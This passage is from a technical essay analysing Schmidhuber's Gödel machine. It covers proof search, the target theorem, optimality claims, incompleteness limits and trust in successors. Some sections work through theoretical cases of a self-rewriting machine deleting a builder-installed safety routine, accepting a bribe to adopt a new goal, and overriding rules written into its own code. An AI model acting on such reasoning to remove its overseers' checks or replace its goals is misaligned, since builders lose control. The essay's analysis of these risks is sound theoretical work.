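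5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time_tp(x) + c_p

where time_tp(x) is the time needed to calculate the limit itself, and d_p and c_p do not depend on x. So if there is a provably faster way to multiply matrices that nobody has discovered, HSEARCH is already within about a factor of 5 of it for large enough matrices.

The obstacle is c_p, which covers the search for the proof. Hutter estimates it at 40 × 2^(L+1) times a term that grows as L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, this is more than 10^300 steps. With c_p this large, it hardly matters that Schmidhuber gives the first factor as just above 1 instead of 5. He elsewhere attributes this improvement to a personal communication from Hutter, whose paper reduces the factor to just above 4.

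HSEARCH's own axioms also cannot prove that HSEARCH is correct, an observation Hutter credits to Peter van Emde Boas. Such a proof would establish that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot prove their own consistency.

Schmidhuber suggests AIXI(t,l), the time-limited version of AIXI, as a first solver. Each of its candidate programs outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. In a set-up phase, AIXI(t,l) goes through all proofs of up to L bits and keeps the programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate their reward. Then, in every cycle, it runs each of these programs for up to t steps and performs the action with the highest estimate.

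The time per cycle is of order t × 2^l. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, choosing a single action could take around 10^36 steps. Schmidhuber gives the set-up time as order L × 2^L. Hutter's own *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives it as order L² × 2^L, because there are 2^L strings to check and each check takes time of order L².

All three methods have fixed search procedures, so they can never reduce these constants. HSEARCH also looks for programs that are provably correct for every input, even when only the current one matters. A Gödel machine has to prove only what affects its utility. For example, if its solver is AIXI(t,l) and the environment rewards each press of a lever, there may be a short proof that it should abandon the long set-up phase and start pressing.

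Schmidhuber later suggested in *POWERPLAY* (2011) that a Gödel machine could start with HSEARCH, which would make it asymptotically optimal even before its first rewrite. This would help little in practice, because the machine would still have HSEARCH's enormous constant c_p. Until it finds its first useful proof, a Gödel machine has the same kind of problem as the methods it is meant to improve on.

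### Reusing earlier proof techniques

BIOPS as described so far does not reuse successful proof techniques. Schmidhuber proposes adding his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, which uses old solutions when it searches for new ones. When a technique proves a target theorem, OOPS freezes it. Later techniques cannot overwrite the frozen technique, but they can run it or edit a copy of it. OOPS then spends half its time on techniques that begin with the most recently frozen one and half on fresh techniques. A technique's early instructions may also change the probabilities of its later ones, so the search can discover better ways of searching.

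If the old techniques turn out to be useless, little time is lost. Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, with a factor of 2 for splitting the time, 2 for repeatedly doubling the time limits and 2 for undoing changes. But doubling can slow the search by a factor of 4 instead of 2 when a program just misses one of the limits, as in the proof above, so 16 is a safer figure.

Schmidhuber's experiment with OOPS used puzzles whose solutions could be tested quickly, instead of proofs. The main one was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. Starting from scratch on a personal computer, OOPS could not solve the puzzle with more than three disks within a week.

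Schmidhuber then started the search on an easier task, writing n 1s followed by n 2s. The search found a general program for this in about seven hours, and one for the Towers of Hanoi within about three more days. The second program began with three instructions that made the instructions of the first program more probable. The whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11), compared with 4.5 × 10^(−14) for its essential part without this help. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about a thousand times faster.

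A speed-up of that size would reduce the 75,000 years in the earlier example to 75. But OOPS has nothing to reuse until the machine has proved its first target theorem, and it can continue after that only if the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place. A builder could give OOPS something to reuse by having the searcher prove a series of easier theorems before the machine starts running. The builder would have to choose the series, since OOPS does not generate easier tasks, and Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen series can take longer than the hard task alone.

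## Deciding when to rewrite: the target theorem and its guarantee of optimality

The searcher may prove thousands of statements about the machine, but only one kind, the target theorem, triggers a rewrite. Schmidhuber chose its form so that a rewrite must be worth more than anything the machine could expect to gain by searching longer, and he calls such rewrites globally optimal. The guarantee is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests, and it depends on an assumption about the axioms that is slightly too weak.

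### The target theorem

One of the bits in the machine's storage s is called switchbit. It starts at 0. The target theorem compares the machine's utility at some step t₁ with this bit set to 1 and with it set to 0:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = b) stands for everything the machine stores at step t₁, with switchbit set to b. So the two sides describe the same machine in the same surroundings, apart from that one bit. If the bit is 1, the machine runs switchprog just after t₁. If it is 0, the machine's present software continues to work on the task and look for other rewrites.

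The formula doesn't include switchprog because switchprog is part of s(t₁). For the same reason, target theorems differ only in the number t₁.

One of the two states will never occur, since the machine either switches or doesn't. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the theorem had been about what happens if switchbit is 1, a machine able to prove that the bit would be 0 could also have proved that switching would bring it very high utility. Replacing the bit avoids this, because the machine has to prove what the altered state would lead to.

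### From a finished proof to a rewrite

The machine keeps changing while a technique works on its proof. The technique therefore has to pick a step t₁ in the future and prove the theorem about the state the machine will be in by then. When it has finished, it calls check(), which does the following:

1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. It works out whether there is enough time left to set switchbit before step t₁. If there isn't, it exits and the search continues.
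3. It sets switchbit to 1.
4. It reads the clock again and again until t₁ has passed.
5. It hands control to switchprog.

No other instruction can change switchbit or start switchprog.

Suppose a technique calls check() at step 5,000,000 with a theorem about step 5,002,000, and the first three stages take 300 steps. It then waits about 1,700 steps and starts switchprog. If the theorem had been about step 5,000,100, check() would have exited, and some technique would have to prove a similar theorem about a later step. Choosing a distant t₁ avoids this problem but wastes time, which the theorem doesn't count because u adds up rewards only from t₁ onwards. A builder might therefore want check() to reject any t₁ that is too far away.

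Schmidhuber's description of check() omits a step that an implementation would need, in which the machine reads switchbit after t₁ and acts on it. Without this step, the machine would start switchprog whatever the value of the bit, so the two sides of the theorem's strict inequality would normally be equal and the inequality would be false.

Switchprog sits in its own part of storage, so it can overwrite the main software p without destroying the instructions it is executing. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result about their own class of self-modifying programs. A program cannot put arbitrary content into the instruction it is executing and keep working, but it can replace all its code by storing the new code as data, passing control to it, and then overwriting the old code.

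### Accepting rewrites that are no worse

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, in which ≥ replaces >:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] ≥ u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

In this version, the machine rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. His example of the agent with the empty fridge uses this version.

However, the relaxed version allows pointless rewrites. If a machine has to wait 1,000 steps for its next input and can earn no reward in the meantime, it could spend that time switching back and forth between two equivalent versions of its software. The strict version forbids this because neither switch gains anything.

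### The Global Optimality Theorem

Taking the first provable improvement looks like a greedy method. Greedy methods often get stuck, because a small improvement now can block a much larger one later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is his answer to this worry:

*If u can be formalized and A is consistent, then whenever the machine executes a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, the utility of starting that switchprog is higher than the utility of waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.*

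For the relaxed version, "higher than" becomes "at least as high as".

The short proof compares the machine's two options at t₁, which are to run the present switchprog or to keep searching. The value of searching depends on everything the present software would go on to do, so it already includes every other switchprog that the searcher might find later, even if there are infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were worth more, the right-hand side of the target theorem would be larger, and the machine could not have proved that the left-hand side is larger, assuming that A is consistent.

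The guarantee of optimality follows almost entirely from how the right-hand side of the target theorem's inequality is defined. The optimality theorem restates the target theorem and adds that it is true.

### A machine with 100,000 cycles left

Suppose a machine has 100,000 cycles left and earns 0.1 per cycle, so that it will earn 10,000 if it never changes. The searcher has found a rewrite that takes 1,000 cycles, during which the machine earns nothing, and then raises the reward to 0.2 per cycle. The rewrite also deletes the searcher, so there can be no others after it. It would earn

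0.2 × 99,000 = 19,800

A greedy machine would accept this. But if the machine waited, the searcher might find a rewrite that earns 0.3 per cycle and has the same switching cost. If that took d cycles, the machine would earn

0.1d + 0.3 × (99,000 − d) = 29,700 − 0.2d

This is more than 19,800 whenever d is below 49,500. To prove the target theorem, the machine therefore has to prove that no such rewrite will turn up within 49,500 cycles. (At exactly 49,500 the two options are equal, and only the relaxed version would allow the switch.) It also has to rule out other rewrites for the periods in the middle column of the table, which depend on how much those rewrites would earn.

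| Reward per cycle after the later rewrite | Cycles to rule out if the present rewrite deletes the searcher | Cycles to rule out if it keeps the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 9,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.25 | 33,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.3 | 49,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 74,250 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 88,000 | 10,000 |

The proof is easy if the axioms limit what any software can earn. Suppose they imply that no program earns more than 0.2 per cycle and that every rewrite takes at least 1,000 cycles. Then waiting d cycles yields at most 19,800 − 0.1d, which is less than 19,800, and the proof doesn't depend on what the searcher would find. The proof is also easy in Schmidhuber's lever-pressing example, because no other behaviour could earn more.

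Without such a limit, the machine could try simulating its own searcher for the next 49,500 cycles. The simulation would normally take at least as long as the search itself, and the searcher may read inputs that haven't arrived yet.

Probability also helps less than one might expect. A person who saw a 5% chance of finding the better rewrite after 10,000 cycles, and otherwise expected to fall back on the present one, would switch now. Waiting would earn 27,700 if the search succeeded and 18,800 if it failed, for an average of 19,245. But the searcher's computations aren't random. If they don't depend on future inputs, whether they will produce a certain proof is a mathematical fact, and ordinary probability theory gives it a probability of 0 or 1. The machine can't determine which without doing the computation or finding a shortcut. The probability axioms in A are for dealing with an uncertain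 environment, and they give the machine no basis for the 5%.

### Keeping the searcher

Now suppose that the present rewrite improves only the solver and leaves the searcher in place. If a 0.3 rewrite turns up after another d cycles of search, the machine can still make it, at the cost of a further 1,000 cycles. It would then earn

0.2d + 0.3 × (98,000 − d) = 29,400 − 0.1d

Waiting for the same rewrite with the old solver would earn 29,700 − 0.2d, as before. Switching now is better whenever d is above 3,000, so the machine has to rule out only the next 3,000 cycles instead of 49,500. If it were wrong, it would lose at most 300 units. The right-hand column of the table shows the same effect for other rewards.

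This seems to make target theorems much easier to prove, and it supports Schmidhuber's expectation that limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones. But the calculation includes the gain from a second rewrite that the machine hasn't found yet. To count that gain in a proof, the machine has to prove that acting on its searcher's future proofs will be beneficial, and a system cannot in general prove that its own proofs are reliable.

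The same difficulty affects the other side of the comparison, the value of continuing the search. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) consider what would happen if A were inconsistent. The unmodified searcher could then prove a target theorem about any program, including, by luck, the best one. A cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot dismiss this possibility on general grounds. They conclude that the machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

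That claim is too strong for a machine that loses reward by waiting. When the axioms cap the reward at 0.2 per cycle, the proof holds whatever the old searcher might do, since even a lucky accident couldn't earn more than the cap. But their argument applies when the axioms allow a better program. The machine then needs a specific reason why the old searcher won't find one in time.

### How much "globally optimal" promises

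The target theorem guarantees only that switching now is better than waiting. A machine that keeps its searcher may know that a 0.3 rewrite will turn up in 10,000 cycles and still be right to make the 0.2 rewrite now. LessWrong's entry on the Gödel machine gives a stronger condition, a proof that the rewrite helps and that no other rewrite "can be proved to be more useful in a reasonable amount of time". That is a natural reading of "globally optimal", but the theorem does not require it.

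A worse searcher therefore makes it easier for a rewrite to qualify as globally optimal. Suppose that one copy of the machine in the example would find the 0.3 rewrite after 10,000 cycles and a second copy would find it after 60,000. In the first copy, the rewrite that deletes the searcher is a mistake, because it earns 19,800 and waiting would earn 27,700. In the second copy, waiting would earn only 17,700, so the same rewrite is globally optimal if the searcher would find no other rewrite. If the searcher is too slow to find a second candidate before the end of the machine's life, any provable improvement is globally optimal.

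Schmidhuber notes that the theorem holds relative to the initial searcher the builder chooses. It is also relative to u and A. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he writes that the machine can be designed so that every rewrite is globally optimal, including those that destroy the proof searcher. This is correct in the theorem's sense, but a reader could easily misread it as saying that the machine stops searching only when it has found the best possible program.

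The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. It holds trivially for a machine whose axioms are too weak to prove any target theorem.

### Consistency is not quite enough

The last step of Schmidhuber's proof goes from "A proves that switching is better" to "switching is better", and he assumes nothing about A except that it is consistent. Zhang and colleagues repeat the step when they extend the theorem to their own programs, writing that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison". In general it doesn't, because consistency ensures only that A does not also prove the opposite, and A can still be wrong.

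The robot that fell down the stairwell is a counterexample, since its axioms could be consistent and its proof was valid. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of axioms in standard first-order logic is true of at least one mathematical structure. So if a consistent A proves a target theorem, the rewrite is the better choice in at least one possible world where the axioms are true. To conclude that it is the better choice in the machine's own world, we have to assume that A is sound.

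Consistency is sometimes enough. If a finite calculation can settle a question, such as whether a given program halts within 1,000 steps, an A strong enough for a Gödel machine can prove the right answer, and it would be inconsistent if it also proved the wrong one. One example is the machine that looks for a short path through a network, with a fixed lifetime and no further input. If A describes its hardware and task correctly, a finite calculation gives the value of each option, so a consistent A cannot prove a false target theorem.

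Without a fixed lifetime this argument fails, even for a purely mathematical task. Take a consistent system F and add the false axiom "F is inconsistent", which causes no contradiction. Suppose a machine using these axioms has a steady job, and its utility function also gives a prize, worth more than the job ever could be, for finding a contradiction in F, however long that takes. The machine can prove that it will win the prize if it gives up its job and checks every proof in F in turn, so it would make that rewrite and search forever. With a known time limit the false axiom would do no harm here, because the machine would have to prove that it will find a contradiction before the deadline, and it cannot prove that if its axioms A are consistent.

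Fallenstein and Soares explicitly make the stronger assumption that the axioms are sound. In their simplified model, an agent has a default action and takes another only if it has a proof that the other's expected utility is at least as high. They argue that, under this assumption, the agent does at least as well as the default, because any other action it takes is provably no worse. The Global Optimality Theorem should be corrected to assume soundness too. A cannot prove its own consistency or soundness, so a builder has to justify the assumption from outside A.

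### One proof for all levels

A programmer can give a learning system a second rule that improves the first learning rule, and a third that improves the second, but the last rule always stays as the programmer wrote it. A Gödel machine doesn't need these extra rules, because the value of a rewrite depends on everything the new software will do, including its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber describes this as a collapse of all the "meta-levels" into one.

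He gives the same reason when he considers what stops a later rewrite from being destructive. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all the rewrites that follow from it. But this proof is about the expected total reward, so a later rewrite can still be destructive. Suppose the machine in the example can prove that replacing its proof searcher with a quick testing procedure has a 90% chance of leading to an average reward of 0.3 per cycle over the remaining 99,000 cycles, and a 10% chance of leading almost at once to a bad rewrite that ends all reward. The expected value is 26,730, well above 19,800. If nothing better is likely to turn up, the machine makes the change despite the 10% risk.

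Collapsing the levels also puts all the difficulty into a single proof. A designer of ordinary learning systems can study one level at a time, but this proof has to account for what the rewritten software will do, what further rewrites it will make and what those will lead to. Sometimes the proof can avoid most of this, for instance by using a limit on the possible reward, or because the rewrite deletes the part of the software that makes rewrites.

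In a 2005 paper, Schmidhuber contrasts his theorem with the guarantees for Hutter's methods, which rely on a fixed search procedure. He writes that his theorem depends crucially on there being no unmodifiable software, but its short proof doesn't use this condition. If part of the searcher were fixed, the machine would have fewer rewrites to choose from, but a true target theorem would still mean that switching was better than waiting.

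### What the machine may rewrite

The rewrites Schmidhuber considers range from changing how the solver and the searcher share computing time to replacing axioms, deleting the searcher or building better hardware. They differ a good deal in what the machine would have to prove.

A rewrite that changes only the solver might make it run an experiment. Suppose 10,000 cycles remain, each earning a reward of 0.1, and an experiment that takes 500 cycles has a 20% chance of revealing a way to earn 0.3 per cycle. The expected reward is 1,330 with the experiment and 1,000 without it. The experiment is worth running even though it will probably show that the old behaviour was best.

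The simplest change to the axioms is to add a theorem the machine has already proved, so that later proofs can start from it. This changes how quickly the machine can prove things, but not what it can prove.

Schmidhuber uses the example of a faster searcher to show that a target theorem can be easy to prove. He suggests that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines will certainly be worth the short time the change takes, and that the machine may be able to prove this without calculating the utility of making the change or of not making it. But a faster searcher is valuable mainly because it finds good rewrites sooner. If the machine can't prove that the rewrites will be good, it can't assume that the speed-up is valuable. An easier proof might be that the faster subroutine leaves more time for the solver, provided that the axioms imply that a solver with more time earns more.

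Deleting the searcher may be among the easiest rewrites to justify near the end of a machine's life. Suppose 1,500 cycles remain. The present solver earns 0.1 per cycle while it shares the computer with the searcher, and would earn 0.12 alone. No other solver can earn more than 0.3 per cycle, and installing one takes at least 1,000 cycles. Even if the searcher found the best possible solver immediately, the machine would earn at most 0.3 × 500 = 150, the same as if it made no change. Deleting the searcher takes 10 cycles, after which the machine earns 0.12 × 1,490, or about 179. If A contains these figures and the machine has no other useful changes to make, the proof takes a few lines of arithmetic.

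### Changing the utility function

Both sides of the target theorem use the present function u, even when the rewrite would replace u. Schmidhuber relies on this to answer the worry about bogus utility functions. Suppose switchprog would install a function that awards a million units per cycle whatever happens. The machine's award would no longer depend on doing its job, so its future reward as measured by u would fall from 10,000, perhaps to zero. If A is sound, the machine cannot prove that this rewrite is an improvement.

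The machine can still change its goal if the change scores high enough under u. A harmless case is a new formula that always ranks the options in the same way but takes less time to calculate. A bribe is less harmless. Suppose someone offers the machine in the example a single reward of 30,000 to adopt a goal of their choosing, after which it would earn nothing more as measured by u. The reward is still larger than the 19,800 from the best rewrite it has found. If the axioms imply that the offer is genuine and that waiting won't bring a better one, the machine can prove the target theorem and will accept. It then uses the new goal instead of u to judge every later rewrite, including any further change of goal.

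The design therefore allows a departure from u only when it is justified under u, which is weaker protection than keeping u in place. Zhang and colleagues show that, in programs able to rewrite all their own code, no rule written into the code can be permanently safe, since the part that enforces the rule can also be rewritten. Unconditional protection has to come from hardware or another system that the program cannot write to. For a Gödel machine, putting u in read-only memory would not be enough, because the rewritten software wouldn't have to use it.

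## Improvements that no proof can reach

A Gödel machine misses two kinds of improvement. Some cannot be proved from its axioms A, so the machine would miss them even with unlimited time and memory. Others have a proof that is too long for the machine to find within its lifetime. Schmidhuber acknowledges both limits and adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem.

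### True improvements without a proof

The first incompleteness theorem implies that if the axiom system A is consistent, some true statements about programs can't be proved from it. The theorem doesn't imply that any of these statements matter to the machine's reward, but Moser and colleagues show that infinitely many do for one simple way of scoring programs.

A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if q scores 1 and p scores 0. Running q for long enough confirms its score, but if p runs forever, no finite run shows that it will never output 1. A computer can work through all proofs in A and list every replacement that A proves to be an improvement. But no computer can list exactly the true improvements, because that would solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program ever stops. So if A is sound,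 its list is incomplete. The list must lack infinitely many improvements, because if it lacked only finitely many, a programmer could complete it by adding them by hand.

This argument is correct, but these improvements are easier to reach than it suggests. A can't prove that the old program scores 0, but since no program scores more than 1, A can prove that q is at least as good as p as soon as q has output 1. A machine with the relaxed target theorem, which has ≥ in place of >, could therefore accept all these replacements. The problem returns if there is a third possible score. Suppose the old program provably scores 1, and the new one scores 2 if it never crashes and 0 if it does. If the new program never crashes but A can't prove this, then A can't prove either version of the target theorem.

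Moser and colleagues' main theorem is that no automatic gate can approve all improvements and nothing else if it must approve or reject every proposed replacement in finite time. Suppose the present program scores 0. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on the candidate's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either approves a program that is no better or rejects an improvement. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop an attacker from finding this candidate, but the candidate still exists.

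However, once the gate has rejected the candidate, a slightly longer calculation shows that the candidate outputs 1, so a second gate with more time could approve it. Every gate therefore has its own blind spot, but the theorem doesn't produce an improvement that all gates miss. The blind spot disappears if the score counts only what a program does within T steps and the gate takes more than T steps to decide, because a candidate that runs the gate can't finish in time.

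### Rice's theorem and finite lives

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as whether all its answers are correct. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then acts as a good solver. The new program is good only if P stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program is good would solve the halting problem.

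The theorem therefore rules out a searcher that sorts all possible rewrites correctly, but a Gödel machine needs only proofs about particular rewrites, which the theorem allows. Schmidhuber also replies that Rice's theorem deals with infinite domains, which are irrelevant to a machine that will meet only finitely many events in its life. He is right about what is decidable, since a machine can find out whether P stops within 10^18 steps by running it. But if the machine has only 10^18 steps left, the answer comes too late. A finite life makes many unprovable improvements provable, but the machine doesn't have enough time to prove them.

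Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to prove that no evaluator can correctly judge every rewrite open to a self-modifying program. They assume that utility depends only on the function a program computes, not on how long it takes. Their result doesn't apply to the typical Gödel machine, because its utility function normally counts every step and the machine's lifetime is usually limited. The same paper nevertheless presents one version of its programs as equivalent to Gödel machines.

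A proof can even cover infinitely many inputs if the axioms contain enough information about the problem. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a program learns a hidden rule by asking a teacher what the rule gives for particular numbers. The rule adds certain digits among the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether the sum is odd. If the program asks about 1, 2 and 4 (001, 010 and 100 in binary), it learns which digits count and can prove what the rule gives for every number. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 isn't enough, because the answers always leave two possible rules, which disagree about 1.

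These proofs rely on knowing the form of the rule in advance. Lu proves that no algorithm can extract this kind of knowledge from arbitrary program code, so a builder may have to supply it as an axiom. Lu also proves that a program that rewrites itself still cannot decide any question that was undecidable with its original resources. This result sets no upper limit on practical improvement, since a program can keep storing answers in a table to answer more and more questions quickly.

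### Tasks with no fastest program

Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem, which concerns running time rather than proof, shows that some tasks have no fastest program. For one such task, every program has a faster alternative that takes only about the logarithm of its running time on all but a finite number of inputs. Where the first program takes 2^1,000 steps, the second takes about 1,000, and a third program is faster still.

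On a task like this, a Gödel machine with an unlimited life could never reach a final, fastest program, and it might be unable to prove that some of the faster programs are faster. But Blum constructed these tasks specially, and his theorem doesn't imply that ordinary tasks are like them. The exceptions may also include every input that a machine with a limited life will ever receive. The target theorem requires only a program that makes switching now better than waiting, not the fastest program.

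### A routine that watches for contradictions

Suppose a machine spends one step in every hundred on a routine that searches all the proofs in A for a contradiction. Its solver uses the other 99 steps and receives 1 unit in each, for an average of 0.99 per step. If the routine finds a contradiction, the builder repairs the axioms and gives the machine 2 units per step from then on. A proposed rewrite deletes the routine and assigns its steps to the solver, which raises the average to 1. Suppose also that A contains these facts and that this is the machine's only chance to rewrite itself.

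In the first case, the machine runs forever and its goal is to maximize its average reward per step. If A is consistent, the routine never finds a contradiction, and deleting it raises the average from 0.99 to 1. If A is inconsistent, the routine eventually finds a contradiction, and keeping it raises the average to 2. So deleting the routine is an improvement exactly if A is consistent. A can prove this equivalence, so a proof in A that deletion is an improvement would give a proof in A that A is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent A has no such proof, so the machine keeps a useless routine forever. The relaxed target theorem doesn't help, because it also requires ruling out the case where keeping the routine earns an average of 2.

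Now suppose the machine has 100 years left, at a billion steps per second. That is about 3 × 10^18 steps, of which the routine gets 3 × 10^16. If it checks strings of bits in order of length and takes 1,000 steps for each, it will check every string of up to 43 bits. That is about five typed characters, too short for a proof of a contradiction in any ordinary encoding. A can prove in a few lines that the routine will not find a contradiction in that time, so the machine can delete the routine.

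A better routine would test programs that write proofs, as BIOPS does, and could find much longer contradictions. If it writes at most one bit per step, it can't produce a proof longer than n = 3 × 10^16 bits. Proving that A has no contradiction of up to n bits is therefore enough to justify deleting the routine. This is a finite claim, so a consistent A can prove it by checking every string of up to n bits. But the number of strings is exponential in n, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) points out.

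Much shorter proofs exist. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews work that began in 1979, when Harvey Friedman proved that a theory's proof of such a claim about itself must be at least n^ε long, for some ε above 0. Friedman asked whether a length polynomial in n is enough, and Pudlák later proved that it is for many theories, including the standard axioms of arithmetic and set theory. The method is to define truth for formulas of limited complexity and show that no proof of up to n bits can lead from true axioms to a false conclusion. This limited definition is enough because such short proofs can't contain more complex formulas. A builder would have to check that the method works for A, because Pudlák also shows that some theories have no polynomial-length proofs of this kind if one of his conjectures is true.

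For theories with finitely many axioms and a convenient inference rule, Pudlák narrowed the range of proof lengths to between n/(log n)² and n, apart from constant factors. If we ignore the constants, the proof for the better routine would have between 10^13 and 3 × 10^16 symbols. Deleting the routine saves 3 × 10^16 steps. At one symbol per step, a proof at the top of this range would use up all the time saved, and one at the bottom would take about three hours. The constants could change both figures greatly. There may also be a shorter proof that this particular routine will find nothing, which would be enough for the machine.

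The machine also has to find the proof. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a single program can construct the proofs for every n in polynomial time. BIOPS could use such a program as a proof technique, so it would also find the proofs in polynomial time, though with the usual enormous constant factor.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) also uses Friedman's bound to derive the second incompleteness theorem in another way. If A could prove that it has no contradictions of any length, it could prove the claim for a particular n by substituting n. The proof would be only a little longer than n written in binary, which for 3 × 10^16 takes 55 digits. Friedman's bound rules out such short proofs when n is large.

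None of these proofs gives a builder a reason to trust A. Pudlák remarks that a consistency proof would be useless in a theory we don't already believe to be consistent. If A is inconsistent, it can prove anything, so the machine's searcher might find a contradiction before the routine does and use it to "prove" that the routine should be deleted. A builder who wants the protection should therefore put the routine where the machine's software can't delete it.

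### Do people do any better?

Schmidhuber's general answer to these limits is that people share them. If a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, he writes, "humans cannot do much either". He ends the paper by arguing that if there is no provably good rewrite, humans won't find one. This is true if it means that people can't find a proof that doesn't exist. But they may still find the rewrite, because they also accept changes based on evidence.

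Suppose a delivery robot receives routing problems drawn at random from a distribution that its axioms, A, specify exactly. A new routing method beats the old one on 6,000 of 10,000 problems. If the new method had at most an even chance of winning each time, the probability of this result would be less than 1 in 10^80, and an engineer would install it. The machine can prove this bound from A. But because the distribution is fully specified, the method's true win rate is a mathematical constant. As with the searcher's future proofs, A gives the machine no basis for assigning probabilities to its possible values, even after the test results.

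If the rate depended on something unknown about the environment, and the builder had supplied a prior for it, A could use the results to prove that the new method has higher expected utility. So the design's probability axioms let it use evidence about an uncertain world, but it can't treat test results as evidence about unproved mathematics, which includes much of what the machine needs to know about its own programs.

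In Lu's experiments, programs learned hidden rules like the one above, with 8, 12 or 16 digits, and several methods decided when to stop asking the teacher. In one setting, where only 1% of the questions came from the full range of inputs, a method that required the answers to prove the whole rule stopped in 4.83% of 600 trials. A method that accepted statistical evidence of an error rate of at most 2% stopped in 90.67%, and Lu observed no error rate above that limit.

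Evidence can also mislead. When 10% of the questions came from the full range, a cruder method that stopped once its predictions had mostly stopped changing exceeded the 2% limit in 193 of 600 trials. The method that required proof did best of all, succeeding in every trial, if it could choose its questions and knew which ones would determine the rule.

Schmidhuber's reply is therefore right about what can be proved, but it doesn't address acting without a proof. A person can install the routing method and accept a small risk of being wrong, while a Gödel machine with these axioms has to keep the old one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test that limits the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

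### Adopting stronger axioms

A person who wanted to delete the watching routine could assume that A is consistent. The machine might try to do the same by adding "A is consistent" to its axioms, which gives a larger system, A+. In A+, it takes only a few lines to prove that deleting the routine is an improvement. Schmidhuber's example of an axiom change adds only theorems that A can already prove, but switchprog can write anything, so it could also install A+. The machine would first have to prove in A that installing A+ raises expected utility.

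This generally means proving that the rewrites the machine would later make using A+ are good. If A+ were inconsistent, it would justify any rewrite at all. A can't prove that A+ is consistent, because this would imply that A is consistent too. (The next section covers the closely related problem of trusting a successor that uses the same axioms.) The machine can sometimes avoid the question, for instance if someone rewards it for installing A+ and the new software will never rewrite itself again.

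Because the machine has a finite life, it might need only a proof that A+ has no contradiction short enough to matter. A has short proofs of this kind about itself, but probably not about A+. Pudlák conjectures that if one theory proves another consistent, the weaker theory has no proofs of length polynomial in n that the stronger one is free of contradictions of up to n bits. The only known general method is brute-force search, which gives proofs of exponential length, so ruling out contradictions of up to 100 bits would take about 10^30 steps. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that if the conjecture is true, a proof in the weaker theory rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. Proving the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP.

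Some stronger axioms take less computation to check. Freund and Pakhomov study adding a statement called slow consistency to Peano arithmetic, which is Robinson arithmetic with the principle of induction. Slow consistency is the statement that, for every x at which a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value, the part of Peano arithmetic with induction only for formulas up to complexity x is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, but it can prove that adding the statement leads to no contradiction in a proof of up to n symbols, and the length of that proof is polynomial in n. A machine could therefore make this check with a more reasonable amount of computation. It would still have to prove that the new axiom would increase its reward. Slow consistency is also too weak to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it wouldn't justify deleting the watching routine.

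A builder who trusts A can avoid this problem by supplying A+ from the start. But A+ can't prove its own consistency either, so a routine that checks A+ for contradictions raises the same problem.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, argue that a Gödel machine can never go beyond what its initial axioms imply. That claim is a little too strong, because observations also enter the machine's proofs as theorems, and the machine can install axioms that don't follow from the old ones if it proves that the change is an improvement. Hegelich and colleagues propose a system that extends its axioms without such a proof, provided that the new system preserves the old one's valid reasoning and settles at least one question the old one left open. They admit that an extension may introduce inconsistencies.

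Even when the extension is consistent, the two conditions are too weak to distinguish a true axiom from a false one. If A is consistent, adding the false axiom "A is inconsistent" preserves every old proof and settles a question that A left open, and so does adding the true axiom "A is consistent".

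## Trusting a successor that also acts on proofs

Many of the most valuable rewrites would produce another Gödel machine, one with a better solver or a faster searcher that still looks for proofs from A and rewrites itself when it finds the right one. To approve such a successor, the machine has to prove that acting on those future proofs will turn out well. The natural way to do this is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that a consistent machine can't prove this about a successor with the same axioms.

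### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "A proves φ". Anyone who thinks A is sound accepts □φ → φ for every statement φ, since it says only that φ is true if A proves it. Löb's theorem is that A can prove this about a statement only if it can prove the statement anyway:

if A proves □φ → φ, then A proves φ

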